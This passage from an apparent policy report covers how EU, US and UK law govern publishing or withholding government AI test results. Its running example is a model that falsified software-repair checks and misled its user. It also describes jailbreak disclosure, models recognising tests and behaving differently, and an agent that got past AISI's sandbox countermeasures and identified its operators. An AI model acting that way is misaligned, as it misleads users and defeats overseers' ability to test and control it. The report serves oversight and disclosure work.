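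1. The supplier marks the parts it considers confidential and names the people or companies whose secrets they are.
2. It justifies each claim.
3. It provides a non-confidential version, with the redactions made in a clear and intelligible way.
4. It briefly describes each piece of redacted information without revealing the secret.
5. If it does not do what the Commission asked, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.
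6. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it tells the supplier that it intends to disclose the information. The supplier has one week to object.
7. If the supplier objects, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision with a disclosure date at least one week after it notifies the supplier.

Under this procedure, the company claiming secrecy must justify it, so a provider cannot mark every page of a test report "confidential" and wait for officials to prove it wrong. The descriptions in the fourth step also show readers what kind of information is missing, so they can judge whether it matters to the finding. For example, a blacked-out paragraph might be labelled "how the monitoring tool detects changes to test files".

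A contested disclosure takes at least two weeks, plus the time the Commission needs to write its decision. The delay gives the supplier time to go to court. In *Pilkington v Commission* (2013), the president of the General Court suspended the publication of parts of a cartel decision while the company's challenge was pending.

Article 9 does not define an "overriding interest". The regulation's introduction discusses a company's interest in getting evidence to defend itself, which is different from a customer's interest in knowing that a product is deceptive. The Commission could argue that the phrase covers both, but a provider could reasonably reply that the article mainly concerns disclosure to the parties.

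Article 9 also seems to anticipate publication. The best sign is a clause that lets the Commission set a deadline for companies to identify any secrets in a Commission decision. A provider already knows its own secrets, so the clause makes most sense if the Commission expects others to read the decision. Those readers could include the public, or a business that builds products on the model and has complained about the provider.

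Under the regulation, once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the provider may see the documents they mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts who promise not to share the contents may normally see the whole file unredacted, except for the authorities' confidential and internal papers. The provider has at least 21 days to reply to the findings. These rights let the provider test the evidence, but they do not make it public, because the provider may use the documents only for the case.

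### Evaluations outside formal proceedings

The Commission can request documents, test a model and ask for measures before it opens proceedings, and it may never open them. For example, an evaluation of a systemic risk could end with the provider fixing the problem. Article 9 does not cover information obtained for such an evaluation.

It is less clear whether Article 9 covers information from an evaluation if the Commission later opens proceedings. The Commission obtained that information for the evaluation rather than for proceedings it had opened, so a strict reading would exclude it. But the regulation applies Article 9's redactions to all documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, regardless of when the Commission obtained them. The Commission would therefore probably use the same procedure for the whole file.

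Even without Article 9, the Commission has to comply with Article 78, Article 339 and the case law. The main precedent is *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986). The Commission was investigating whether AKZO, a Dutch chemicals company, had tried to drive a small rival out of the market. It gave the rival documents that AKZO considered secret, and told AKZO only afterwards. The Court of Justice said that business secrets deserve very special protection. It held that, before handing over the documents, the Commission should have heard AKZO's views, adopted a reasoned decision and given the company a chance to challenge it in court.

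AKZO therefore supplies the core of Article 9's notice procedure for information obtained outside proceedings, but not the timetable, the duty to describe each redaction or the rule that lets the Commission disregard unsupported claims. The Commission could ask a provider to follow Article 9's steps voluntarily, but if the provider replied with vague objections, officials would have to assess the claims themselves.

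Publishing outside proceedings can also be unfair. In *Pergan v Commission* (2007), the Commission had published a cartel decision describing the involvement of a company whose conduct was too old for a formal finding of guilt. The court ruled that the Commission should have removed the references, because the company could not challenge them and they could damage its reputation. A report that a provider had broken the AI Act would raise the same problem if no decision followed. A report that a model falsified six checks in fifty is easier to defend, because it describes a product without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

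### One finding by two routes

Suppose an expert appointed by the Commission repeats the earlier test of fifty software repairs on a model already on sale, and again finds that the model falsified six checks and misled its user. The expert could see reasoning that is hidden from ordinary customers, and the provider's engineers explained how their monitoring tool works. The provider's logging was off throughout the test.

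If the Commission was investigating a systemic risk and has opened no proceedings, it has no fixed procedure for publication. The Commission would be wise to send the provider a draft and the transcripts of the six runs, since the provider has no other record of them and does not yet have a right to see the file. The provider might accept that the model's name and the count are not secret, but object to any quotation from the reasoning because competitors could learn from it. It would certainly object to a description of the monitoring tool.

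The Commission could then publish the model's name, the test conditions, the count and a summary of the model's answers to its users. It should avoid suggesting that the provider broke the law. If the provider still objected to publication of the count, the Commission would have to explain in a reasoned decision why the count was not a business secret, and allow time for a court challenge. The Commission could also publish nothing, for example because the provider had promised a repair, and the Act would not require it to give the public a reason.

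Suppose the provider had told the Commission, in a reply under Article 91, that its model never falsified checks, although its own records showed otherwise. The Commission opens proceedings against it for supplying misleading information and sends it the preliminary findings. The provider sees the transcripts that the findings rely on, its outside experts examine the rest of the file, and it replies in writing. The Commission then adopts a decision to fine it.

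Before releasing the decision, the Commission asks the provider to identify its secrets. The provider marks the model's name, the count, four extracts from the reasoning and two pages on the monitoring tool. Its claim for the name fails because the model is on sale. For the count, it might offer a range, such as "between 10% and 20% of runs". The Commission often accepts ranges for market shares in competition cases. The true rate is 12%, so readers would still know roughly how large the problem is, but they could no longer tell that the test had only fifty runs.

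The Commission could reject the range on the ground that customers can measure the rate themselves. The provider would have a week to object, and the Commission could then set a date for disclosure. The two pages on the monitoring tool would probably stay secret, with a line describing what they covered. The extracts are the hardest to decide on. They may reveal something about how the provider trains its models, but they are also the best evidence that the model meant its user to believe the repair worked. The Commission could paraphrase them, as AISI did in its August report, or argue for an overriding interest in disclosing the one or two sentences that matter most.

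The Commission might publish much the same facts through formal proceedings as it would by simply reporting a model's behaviour. Formal proceedings would give the provider a better chance to correct mistakes and the public a clearer account of what had been removed, but they could take far longer. They would also require the Commission to prove that the provider had done something wrong, which a report would not.

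### What the Commission has published so far

As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the results of any evaluation under Article 92. Its enforcement powers were only a few months old by then. The Act does not require it to announce that it has tested a model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept results private or has none.

The AI Office's stated approach also makes early publication unlikely. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the office prefers to check compliance through "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. It has held these dialogues since 2025 and may use its formal powers if they prove insufficient. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, which has its own rules on the safety summaries that companies publish.

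Dialogue may get a fault repaired faster than a formal investigation, and engineers may speak more freely if they are not expecting a fine. But dialogue does not have to end in a decision or a public report. If a provider told the AI Office privately that its model falsified checks, and then fixed the problem, customers who had relied on those checks might never find out. They could request the office's records under the EU's law on public access to documents, but they would first need a reason to suspect the records existed.

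## Security reasons for withholding results

Officials may think that part of a test report is dangerous to publish even if the developer does not object. Publishing it might help an attacker, expose an unfixed weakness, spoil a test, or hint at what an intelligence agency is studying. A reader might also piece together a secret from facts that look harmless separately. Because these harms arise in different ways, each justifies removing a different part of a report.

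### Details that help an attacker

In the earlier example of fifty software repairs, one transcript contained a working attack on widely used server software. If the evaluator published the whole transcript, an attacker could copy the attack without needing the model or the skill to find the flaw. A prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards is just as easy to copy.

This risk justifies removing the attack code, the exact prompts and the name of the vulnerable component, but rarely the number of successful attacks or the test conditions, which are of little use to an attacker. An attacker can learn from the model's name which tool to try, but attackers can test commercial models for themselves.

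British officials have released findings without the methods behind them. In December 2025 the UK government announced that every system the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. That finding is useful to customers but gives attackers almost no help. AISI has, however, made some of its attack research public. In February 2026 it introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request.

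Withholding details also makes it harder to defend against attacks. A company that runs the server software needs to know which component to switch off, and a security firm needs a sample of the attack to detect it. Evaluators can privately send defenders a fuller report but cannot reach everyone who uses the software.

### Unfixed weaknesses and timed release

An attack is most dangerous between its discovery and its repair, so this reason for secrecy should usually expire. Software security has a long-established way of handling that interval, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

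1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor or to a coordinator.
2. The vendor reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The parties agree on an embargo, a period in which nobody publishes the flaw and the vendor works on a fix.
4. The coordinator tells any other vendors whose products have the same flaw.
5. The vendor releases the fix, and the finder or coordinator publishes an account of the problem.

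*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) recommends that AI companies adopt this system. It cites CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has brokered fixes between software vendors since 1988. Embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, and no single vendor could suppress a finding indefinitely.

AI companies often give researchers limited options for reporting or publishing flaws. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's bounty programme for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction bars participants from disclosing even repaired weaknesses without the company's consent. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks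 lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

Secrecy may also protect less than it seems to, because an attacker who doesn't know about one jailbreak may easily find another. One researcher found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

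Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's AISI and NCSC welcomed disclosure programmes in September 2025, but warned that sorting through submitted reports could take a lot of work. The agencies also asked how to handle attacks that transfer between models, and how to judge severity without knowing where a customer uses the model.

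*Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between vulnerability disclosure and AI security, argues that adapting existing processes to AI is "doomed to fail", partly because it is unclear who owns a vulnerability. It is also hard to decide when a developer has fixed a model. A software patch can close a flaw completely, but retraining might only reduce the rate at which a model falsifies repairs from 12% to 3%.

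That difficulty is a reason to adapt the process. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports of bad outputs state how often those outputs occur. A sensible start would be for the evaluator to repeat the same test after the developer's fix and publish both rates, without claiming that the problem is gone.

A government evaluator could therefore release its findings in stages. If the model is on sale, the evaluator could warn customers within days that the model falsified its checks in six of fifty runs. It could give the developer ninety days to respond before publishing edited transcripts. It would disclose the attack on server software on a separate timetable, because that software's maintainers have to fix the flaw. The June 2026 White House order told officials to form a clearinghouse that validates software vulnerabilities and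 coordinates patches. The clearinghouse could handle the server flaw, but it has no obvious way to handle a model that misleads its users.

The embargo needs a deadline, because if it lasts until the developer is satisfied with its repair, a developer can keep the finding secret forever by doing nothing.

### Test contamination

Developers train models on text from much of the public web, so a published test question may accidentally enter a later model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes indirect routes, including blog posts and solution write-ups that change a problem's wording but keep its structure. A government report that describes a task closely could therefore spoil it for future testing, even without quoting it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that copies of new tests spread quickly through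 code repositories and forums, which makes them hard to exclude from training.

Contamination is common in exam-style tests. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched large collections of training text for popular test questions. In one collection, it classed 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, as contaminated.

The effect on scores is less certain. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, cites an experiment that compared a public arithmetic test with a private one built to match it. Several families of models did up to 13% worse on the private test. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Most models did better on the public tasks. The gaps ranged from 0.8 percentage points in favour of the private tasks to 9.6 in favour of the public ones. *MCP-Atlas* treats these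 gaps as a reason to investigate and does not claim that they prove contamination.

Contamination is a good reason to withhold the tasks, their solutions and the scoring program, but a poor reason to withhold results, because knowing that one model falsified six repairs does not help another model make those repairs properly.

Evaluators can also show readers what a private test is like. *NitiBench+* keeps 500 of its 1,670 questions permanently private but releases a separate set for validation. Thirteen models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 (1 would mean an identical order). *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, includes a procedure that lets a third party audit its private questions without seeing them. A government could use similar methods to let outsiders check a test of deception.

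### Whether published accounts help models recognise tests

For tests of deception, evaluation awareness is a greater worry than memorisation. These tests often have no answer to memorise, but a model that recognises the scenario may behave well until the test is over.

Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, achieved an AUROC above 0.7 on each of six models. This means that, given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the probe would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal activity reflected the distinction, but that does not prove they acted on it. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned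 that it might be in a test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly identify some tasks as tests and behave differently in them.

None of this shows that published reports are to blame. The only evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on what models learn from text. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared models trained with and without government test reports.

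In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models, small by current standards, on varying amounts of writing about AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The results suggest that writing about AI can influence models trained on it, though the experiment did not measure whether models recognised tests.

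It also raises a concern about government reports on deception, because these reports are writing about misbehaving AI. But the experiment offers an alternative to secrecy, since developers could add more examples of good behaviour to the training data.

Other researchers have taught models invented facts by fine-tuning them (training them further) on synthetic documents. In *Propensities Please* (2026), models trained on about a million tokens of text, or roughly 750,000 words, recalled one or two key facts well. A 5,000-word government report would have to appear about 150 times to reach that volume. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a larger design, with 11 key facts and at least one document generated from each of 33,000 ideas.

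These experiments used a training stage devoted to the chosen documents, whereas a government report would be a tiny part of a frontier model's training data. One report is therefore unlikely to teach a model much. But a model might learn a distinctive detail, such as the name of a simulated company or the automated reply an agent gets when it asks for permission, if news coverage and technical discussion repeated it often enough.

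Evaluators can change those details between tests and publish the exact prompts only after they retire a test. They can also mark documents with a "canary", a unique string of characters that helps developers find the documents and exclude them from training data. A canary works only if developers look for it and copies of the document preserve it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which AISI researchers helped to develop, measures how easily models recognise a particular test. An evaluator could use it to check whether publishing a report helps later models recognise the tests it describes, by comparing models trained before and after the report appeared. Newer models may be better at spotting tests for other reasons, so the evaluator should also compare them on a similar test that nobody has described in public. Until someone does this, the risk is plausible enough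 to justify keeping the prompts private for a while, but too uncertain to justify withholding how often a model deceived.

### Intelligence interests and combined facts

The choice of test tasks can reveal what a government fears or what it knows how to do. If an agency repeatedly tested models on one foreign company's pump controllers, readers might guess that it was preparing to attack or defend those controllers. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that the June order's classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

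This reason justifies removing the targets, the names of the agencies that proposed them, and sometimes the scores for particular kinds of attack. Hickok objects that the benchmark's secrecy also leaves the public and many security professionals at critical infrastructure companies uninformed. She notes that the order does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress. Such a summary could give the number of models tested and the general kinds of danger found without identifying a target. An ordinary test of whether a coding assistant lies about its repairs has no secret targets, so this reason would rarely apply to it.

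Sometimes facts are sensitive only in combination, which people often call the mosaic effect. Suppose one report dates a series of tests to March, another names a military laboratory in its acknowledgments, and a third lists the equipment the evaluators bought. Together they might reveal which weapon the laboratory was examining that month.

An experiment the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 illustrates the risk. AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a restricted environment on its research platform. The agent got past the first countermeasures, worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together when the institute had carried out some of its research. Transcripts may contain similar clues in file names, account names and timestamps. An editor can usually replace these with neutral labels, as AISI did with names in its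 August technical report.

The mosaic argument is easy to abuse, because almost any fact might reveal something when combined with another. Officials who rely on it should at least have to tell an independent reviewer which secret they are protecting and which facts would reveal it.

### What American officials may classify

A security concern does not automatically make a test result classified. The main classification rules are in Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009). The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* guide described it as the governing order in January 2025, and no president appears to have replaced it since.

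Officials may classify new information only if it meets four conditions:

1. The person classifying it has the authority to do so.
2. The US government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
3. It belongs to a listed category, such as intelligence methods, technological matters relating to national security, or vulnerabilities of infrastructure relating to national security.
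4. Unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and the official can identify or describe the damage.

The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials the president designates have the authority to classify information, and they may delegate it in writing. A CAISI tester without this authority cannot classify a worrying result. The tester must protect the result and promptly send it to an agency with the relevant expertise and authority, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

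CAISI's own results meet the second condition because a government body produced them. A developer's tests of its own model generally do not, unless the developer ran them for the government. Sending CAISI a copy gives the government control of that copy but not of the original. Officials also cannot use the order to classify an attack that a private researcher discovered independently.

Nuclear weapons information may be an exception, because the government has argued that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers some privately produced material. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had assembled largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

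The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error; to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency; to restrain competition; or to delay the release of information that does not need protection. An AI developer is an organisation, so officials may not classify a finding of deception merely to spare the developer bad publicity. The order also forbids them to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

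These bans depend on officials' motives, which are hard to prove. The duty to identify the damage may be a better check, because it gives a reviewer something specific to question. People with authorised access can challenge a classification before an impartial official or panel, then appeal to an interagency panel. Outsiders must use other routes, chiefly a Freedom of Information Act request.

The order also allows a limited form of the mosaic argument. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that meets the conditions for classification and that none of them reveals on its own.

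The classification system provides for redaction by requiring agencies to mark which parts of a document are classified. When only a small amount of the material is classified, the agency should put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable. Officials must also set a date or event that ends the classification. If they cannot identify an earlier one, the default is ten years, which they may extend to 25. Special rules apply to human intelligence sources and key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction.

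These safeguards apply only when officials classify something. Officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing in June 2026. They did not need to classify its reports to do this, so they did not have to describe any damage or set a release date.

### The Official Secrets Act 1989

The UK's *Official Secrets Act 1989* makes certain unauthorised disclosures a crime but does not set up a classification system. A civil servant who publishes a report as part of their official duties has lawful authority, so the act does not stop AISI from publishing its results. Those at risk of prosecution are mainly employees, contractors and others who disclose results without permission.

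For most civil servants and government contractors, whether an unauthorised disclosure is a crime depends on its subject and its likely effect:

| Subject | Effect that makes the disclosure a crime |
|---|---|
| Security and intelligence | Damage to the work of the security and intelligence services |
| Defence | Damage to the armed forces' capability, loss of life, or danger to British interests or citizens abroad |
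| International relations | Danger to British interests or citizens abroad, or serious obstruction of those interests |
| Crime | Someone commits an offence as a result, or the authorities find it harder to prevent or detect one |

In each case, the disclosure need only be likely to cause harm. The accused has a defence if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to believe, that the disclosure would cause that harm.

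Members of the intelligence services face a stricter rule. They commit an offence by disclosing any information about security or intelligence that they obtained through their work, even if the disclosure causes no damage. A minister can extend this rule to other people by serving them with a written notice, which lasts five years and is renewable. An AISI tester who worked closely with GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, might receive such a notice.

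Results from foreign partners get extra protection. If CAISI gave AISI a result in confidence, the fact that it was confidential might be enough on its own to show that a leak was likely to harm British interests abroad. The American order similarly presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information causes damage. A joint evaluation may therefore be harder to publish than a national one, unless the partners agree in advance on what they will release.

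Unlike the American order, the act does not list forbidden motives, but embarrassing a developer or a minister is not in itself one of the harms in the table. Someone accused of a leak cannot rely on the public interest defence available for breach of confidence. In *R v Shayler* (2002), which concerned a former intelligence officer, the House of Lords refused to read such a defence into the act. *The Official Secrets Acts and Official Secrecy*, a House of Commons Library briefing, describes prosecutions as rare, at fewer than one a year, and notes that the Attorney General must decide whether to prosecute. The possibility of prosecution may still discourage staff from speaking.

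### A rate, a transcript and a working attack

Suppose CAISI and AISI each have three items from the test of fifty repairs: the count of six falsified repairs, a transcript of one of them, and the attack on server software from another.

American officials would struggle to justify classifying the count for an ordinary commercial model because, although the government produced the figure, it is hard to describe how disclosing it would damage national security. Classification could be easier to justify if the model helped run a military network, because an enemy might benefit from knowing how often the model hid its failures. In Britain, an employee who leaked the commercial model's count would probably not commit an offence under the 1989 act, though they might lose their job or breach a duty of confidence.

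Officials need to review the transcript line by line. American officials might be able to classify a passage that reveals an intelligence agency's interest in a particular system, but they would have to mark it separately from the rest. A British employee who leaked the passage might damage the work of the intelligence services. Releasing the model's false statement to its user would rarely harm national security or intelligence work. Neither law protects a test from contamination as such, so officials could classify the task instructions only if spoiling the test would damage national security. An agency could still choose not to publish the instructions.

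The case for secrecy is strongest for the working attack. If the server software supports critical infrastructure, American officials could probably classify the attack as a vulnerability relating to national security. In Britain, leaking it would probably be a crime because someone could use it to break into computers. Neither law would necessarily prevent authorised staff from warning the software's maintainers, although American officials might first have to declassify the details or find recipients cleared to see them.

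American officials could also set the classification to end when a fix is released. Attackers may study the fix to learn how the flaw worked, and many users install updates late, so keeping the results classified for a few more weeks might be reasonable. Officials should set a final date in case the maintainers never release a fix.

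## Requests for unpublished results under freedom of information law

When officials choose not to publish a test result, outsiders can still request it under access-to-information laws in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. All three laws give a right to see official records, list the exceptions, and let requesters challenge a refusal in a court or tribunal.

Suppose a journalist asks CAISI, AISI and the AI Office for any report finding that a named model deceived its testers. The model is sold to the public, and each body holds an unpublished report on the test of fifty software repairs. The report records six falsified repairs, describes the test conditions and concludes that the model was deceptive. It also contains the private test tasks, transcripts, reasoning that customers cannot see, a description of the developer's monitoring tool and a working attack on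 server software.

No court, tribunal or information regulator appears to have ruled on a request for a government's test results on a frontier model. Predictions about what each government body would have to release therefore rest on the statutes and on cases about other kinds of records.

### The American exemptions

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), 5 U.S.C. 552, lets any person request records from a federal agency, which normally has 20 working days to decide whether to comply. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue. The judge reviews the refusal afresh, and the agency has to justify each exemption it claims.

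CAISI would probably start with Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", including a company. The leading case is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food stamp payments. Lower courts had generally required proof that releasing the information would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is essential.

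The description of the monitoring tool easily meets this test. The count probably does not, because CAISI produced it. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), reporters asked which banks had borrowed from the Federal Reserve during the financial crisis, and how much. An appeals court held that the Fed had not "obtained" these details from the banks, because it had generated them itself by lending. The transcripts are harder to classify, because the developer's model wrote them in response to CAISI's tasks. The hidden reasoning reached CAISI only through the developer's special access, so it looks more like something the developer supplied.

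Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and it could allow the government to withhold the count even if no other exemption applies. If CAISI tested the model under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the five-year protection for commercially sensitive results could exempt them from FOIA. Whether a requester can get the count may therefore depend on the form of the unpublished agreements.

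A second Exemption 3 statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, requires officials to withhold "cyber threat indicators" that companies share under it, including descriptions of security vulnerabilities. The act might cover the server attack if the developer had reported it, but a lie about a software repair would probably not count as a cyber threat indicator.

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. Officials can classify a record even after someone has requested it, if a senior official reviews each document individually. Judges tend to defer to agencies on secrecy. For example, FOIA Advisor (2026) summarises a March ruling that the CIA was largely justified in withholding records about its misconduct investigations, under several exemptions including 1 and 3. But deference has limits and would not help agencies much in withholding the count, which officials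 would struggle to classify.

Exemption 5 covers internal government papers that a litigant could not normally obtain in court, including drafts and advice that come before a decision. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), two agencies had drafted opinions that a proposed rule would harm endangered species. The rule then changed, and they never finalised the drafts. The Supreme Court let them withhold the drafts, even though the agencies issued no later opinions on the original proposal. This is a problem for anyone seeking CAISI's work, because a report that staff abandoned after the June 2026 instruction may remain a draft permanently.

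Exemption 5 does not normally protect facts that an agency can separate from its advice. CAISI might have to release the count and the false statements the model made to its user, but could withhold the evaluators' conclusion that the model was deceptive. It could not easily use the exemption to withhold the developer's comments on the draft. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat letters from Native American tribes as internal papers, because the tribes were arguing for their own interests in a dispute over water.

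No exemption fits the private test tasks well. Agencies once used Exemption 2, on internal rules and practices, to protect material whose release would defeat its purpose, but the Supreme Court confined that exemption to personnel matters in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Unless the tasks are classified or a CRADA protects them, CAISI might have trouble preventing their release under FOIA, which could contaminate the tests.

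### The harm test, separable parts and the developer's lawsuit

Since 2016, an agency has also had to show that it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that an exemption protects, unless the law prohibits disclosure. In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), an appeals court rejected general warnings that disclosure would discourage frank discussion and held that the FBI had to explain the likely harm concretely.

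For Exemption 4, the court in *Seife v. FDA* (2022) looked for harm to the commercial interests of the company that had supplied the information. Commercial harm is therefore relevant again, although *Argus Leader* removed it from the definition of "confidential". An agency might argue that it need not show harm because the Trade Secrets Act already prohibits disclosure. How that Act interacts with FOIA is not fully settled.

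An agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and must normally mark what it removed and why. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress and is outside FOIA, has shown that evaluators can release dangerous results in part. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes covert tests in which Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT each gave investigators information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO published the finding in November but withheld the prompts and methods that had defeated the safeguards, and did not say which platform had produced which detailed result. Given GAO's example, CAISI would struggle to argue that it could not release any part of a report on software repairs.

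Executive Order 12600 (1987) generally requires an agency to notify a company when it may have to release the company's confidential commercial information, and to give the company time to object. If the agency rejects the objections, it must explain why and give a date for disclosure. The company can then sue to block the release in a "reverse FOIA" suit, as Chrysler did. An AI developer would have a good case for withholding details of its monitoring tool but a poor one for withholding the count. Even a weak lawsuit can delay a release until the finding is out of date.

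### The lawsuit over the American testing framework

Protect Democracy's suit over the unpublished testing framework is the closest thing yet to a legal test of these rules for AI evaluations. On 7 August 2026, the group asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau for the framework's text, its legal authority and the participants' names. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026) states that the cyber director's office said it would need more than 20 days. The Treasury and the export control bureau had not acknowledged the requests by 1 September, when the group sued.

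The government answered on 30 October by withholding everything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) sets out the government's index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages:

- The seven-page framework, dated 31 July, which the government withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5.
- A seven-page draft executive order from May, withheld under Exemption 5.
- Another 28 records, mostly emails, telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access to a covered model. The government withheld these under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, because it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists.

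The Exemption 1 claim is hard to reconcile with officials' earlier statements. El-Mallawany told the court that the White House had reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified. A White House spokesperson, quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the framework later, but a judge would probably want to know who did so and when.

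The Exemption 3 claim relies on the 2015 cybersecurity act, which was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. Expiry would not matter much here, because the act continues to protect information that companies shared before that date, and the emails are all earlier. A more serious objection is that a framework written by officials does not look like a threat indicator shared by a company.

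Exemption 5 may be the government's strongest ground for withholding. The ordinary protection for drafts and advice should not cover a finished policy, but the government's letter also cites the presidential communications privilege. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* notes that courts treat this privilege as harder to overcome than others. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a judge ordered the release of a presidential directive on development aid that had circulated well beyond the president's close advisers. The administration has circulated its framework even more widely, by showing it to private companies.

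As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal. A victory for Protect Democracy would not itself release any test results, because the group did not ask for evaluations or send its requests to NIST. But it might reveal what the government has promised developers about secrecy, which a requester would need to know before challenging a refusal by CAISI.

At least one request went to NIST. In March 2025, the conservative Christian legal group ADF asked for communications between US AI Safety Institute staff and members of the institute's industry consortium that mentioned terms such as "misinformation" (ADF, 2025). No outcome appears to be public.

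The planned transfer of CAISI officials to the White House could make future records unavailable under FOIA. The cyber director's office and the science office both responded to FOIA requests from Protect Democracy, but the Supreme Court held in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980) that the act does not cover the president's personal staff or units whose only function is to advise him. If such a unit held the only copy of a test report, a journalist could not use FOIA to get it.

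### The British exemptions

Anyone can make a request under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and a public authority normally has 20 working days to answer. The AI Security Institute's GOV.UK page now describes it as part of the Cabinet Office, so new requests should go there. A dissatisfied requester can ask for an internal review, complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal.

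Most British exemptions are "qualified", which means officials may withhold information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. This test does not apply to "absolute" exemptions.

| Section | What it protects | Public interest test |
|---|---|---|
| 22A | Continuing research that will lead to a published report, if early release would do harm | Yes |
| 23 | Information from or about the security and intelligence bodies | No |
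| 24 | Other information that officials must withhold to safeguard national security | Yes |
| 27 | Relations with other states, and information they supplied in confidence | Yes |
| 35 | The making of government policy | Yes |
| 36 | Frank advice and the effective conduct of public affairs | Yes |
| 41 | Information from outsiders, if releasing it would be an actionable breach of confidence | No, but the law of confidence has its own public interest defence |
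| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes |

While a study is in progress, AISI can use section 22A to withhold data that the final report will leave out, such as test tasks and transcripts, as long as someone intends to publish a report of the research. If AISI has finished the study and decided to publish nothing, it can no longer rely on the section. A requester should therefore ask whether AISI still plans a report.

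Section 41 covers only information that AISI obtained from someone else, so AISI has to withhold less under it than a developer might expect. The monitoring tool qualifies and the hidden reasoning probably does, but the count probably does not, for the same reason as in the United States. AISI's access agreements might not qualify either. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), an airport owner had refused to release its agreement with Ryanair, and the tribunal held that a concluded contract is generally not information that one party obtained from the other. On the same approach, a requester could obtain at least the publication clauses of AISI's agreement with a developer.

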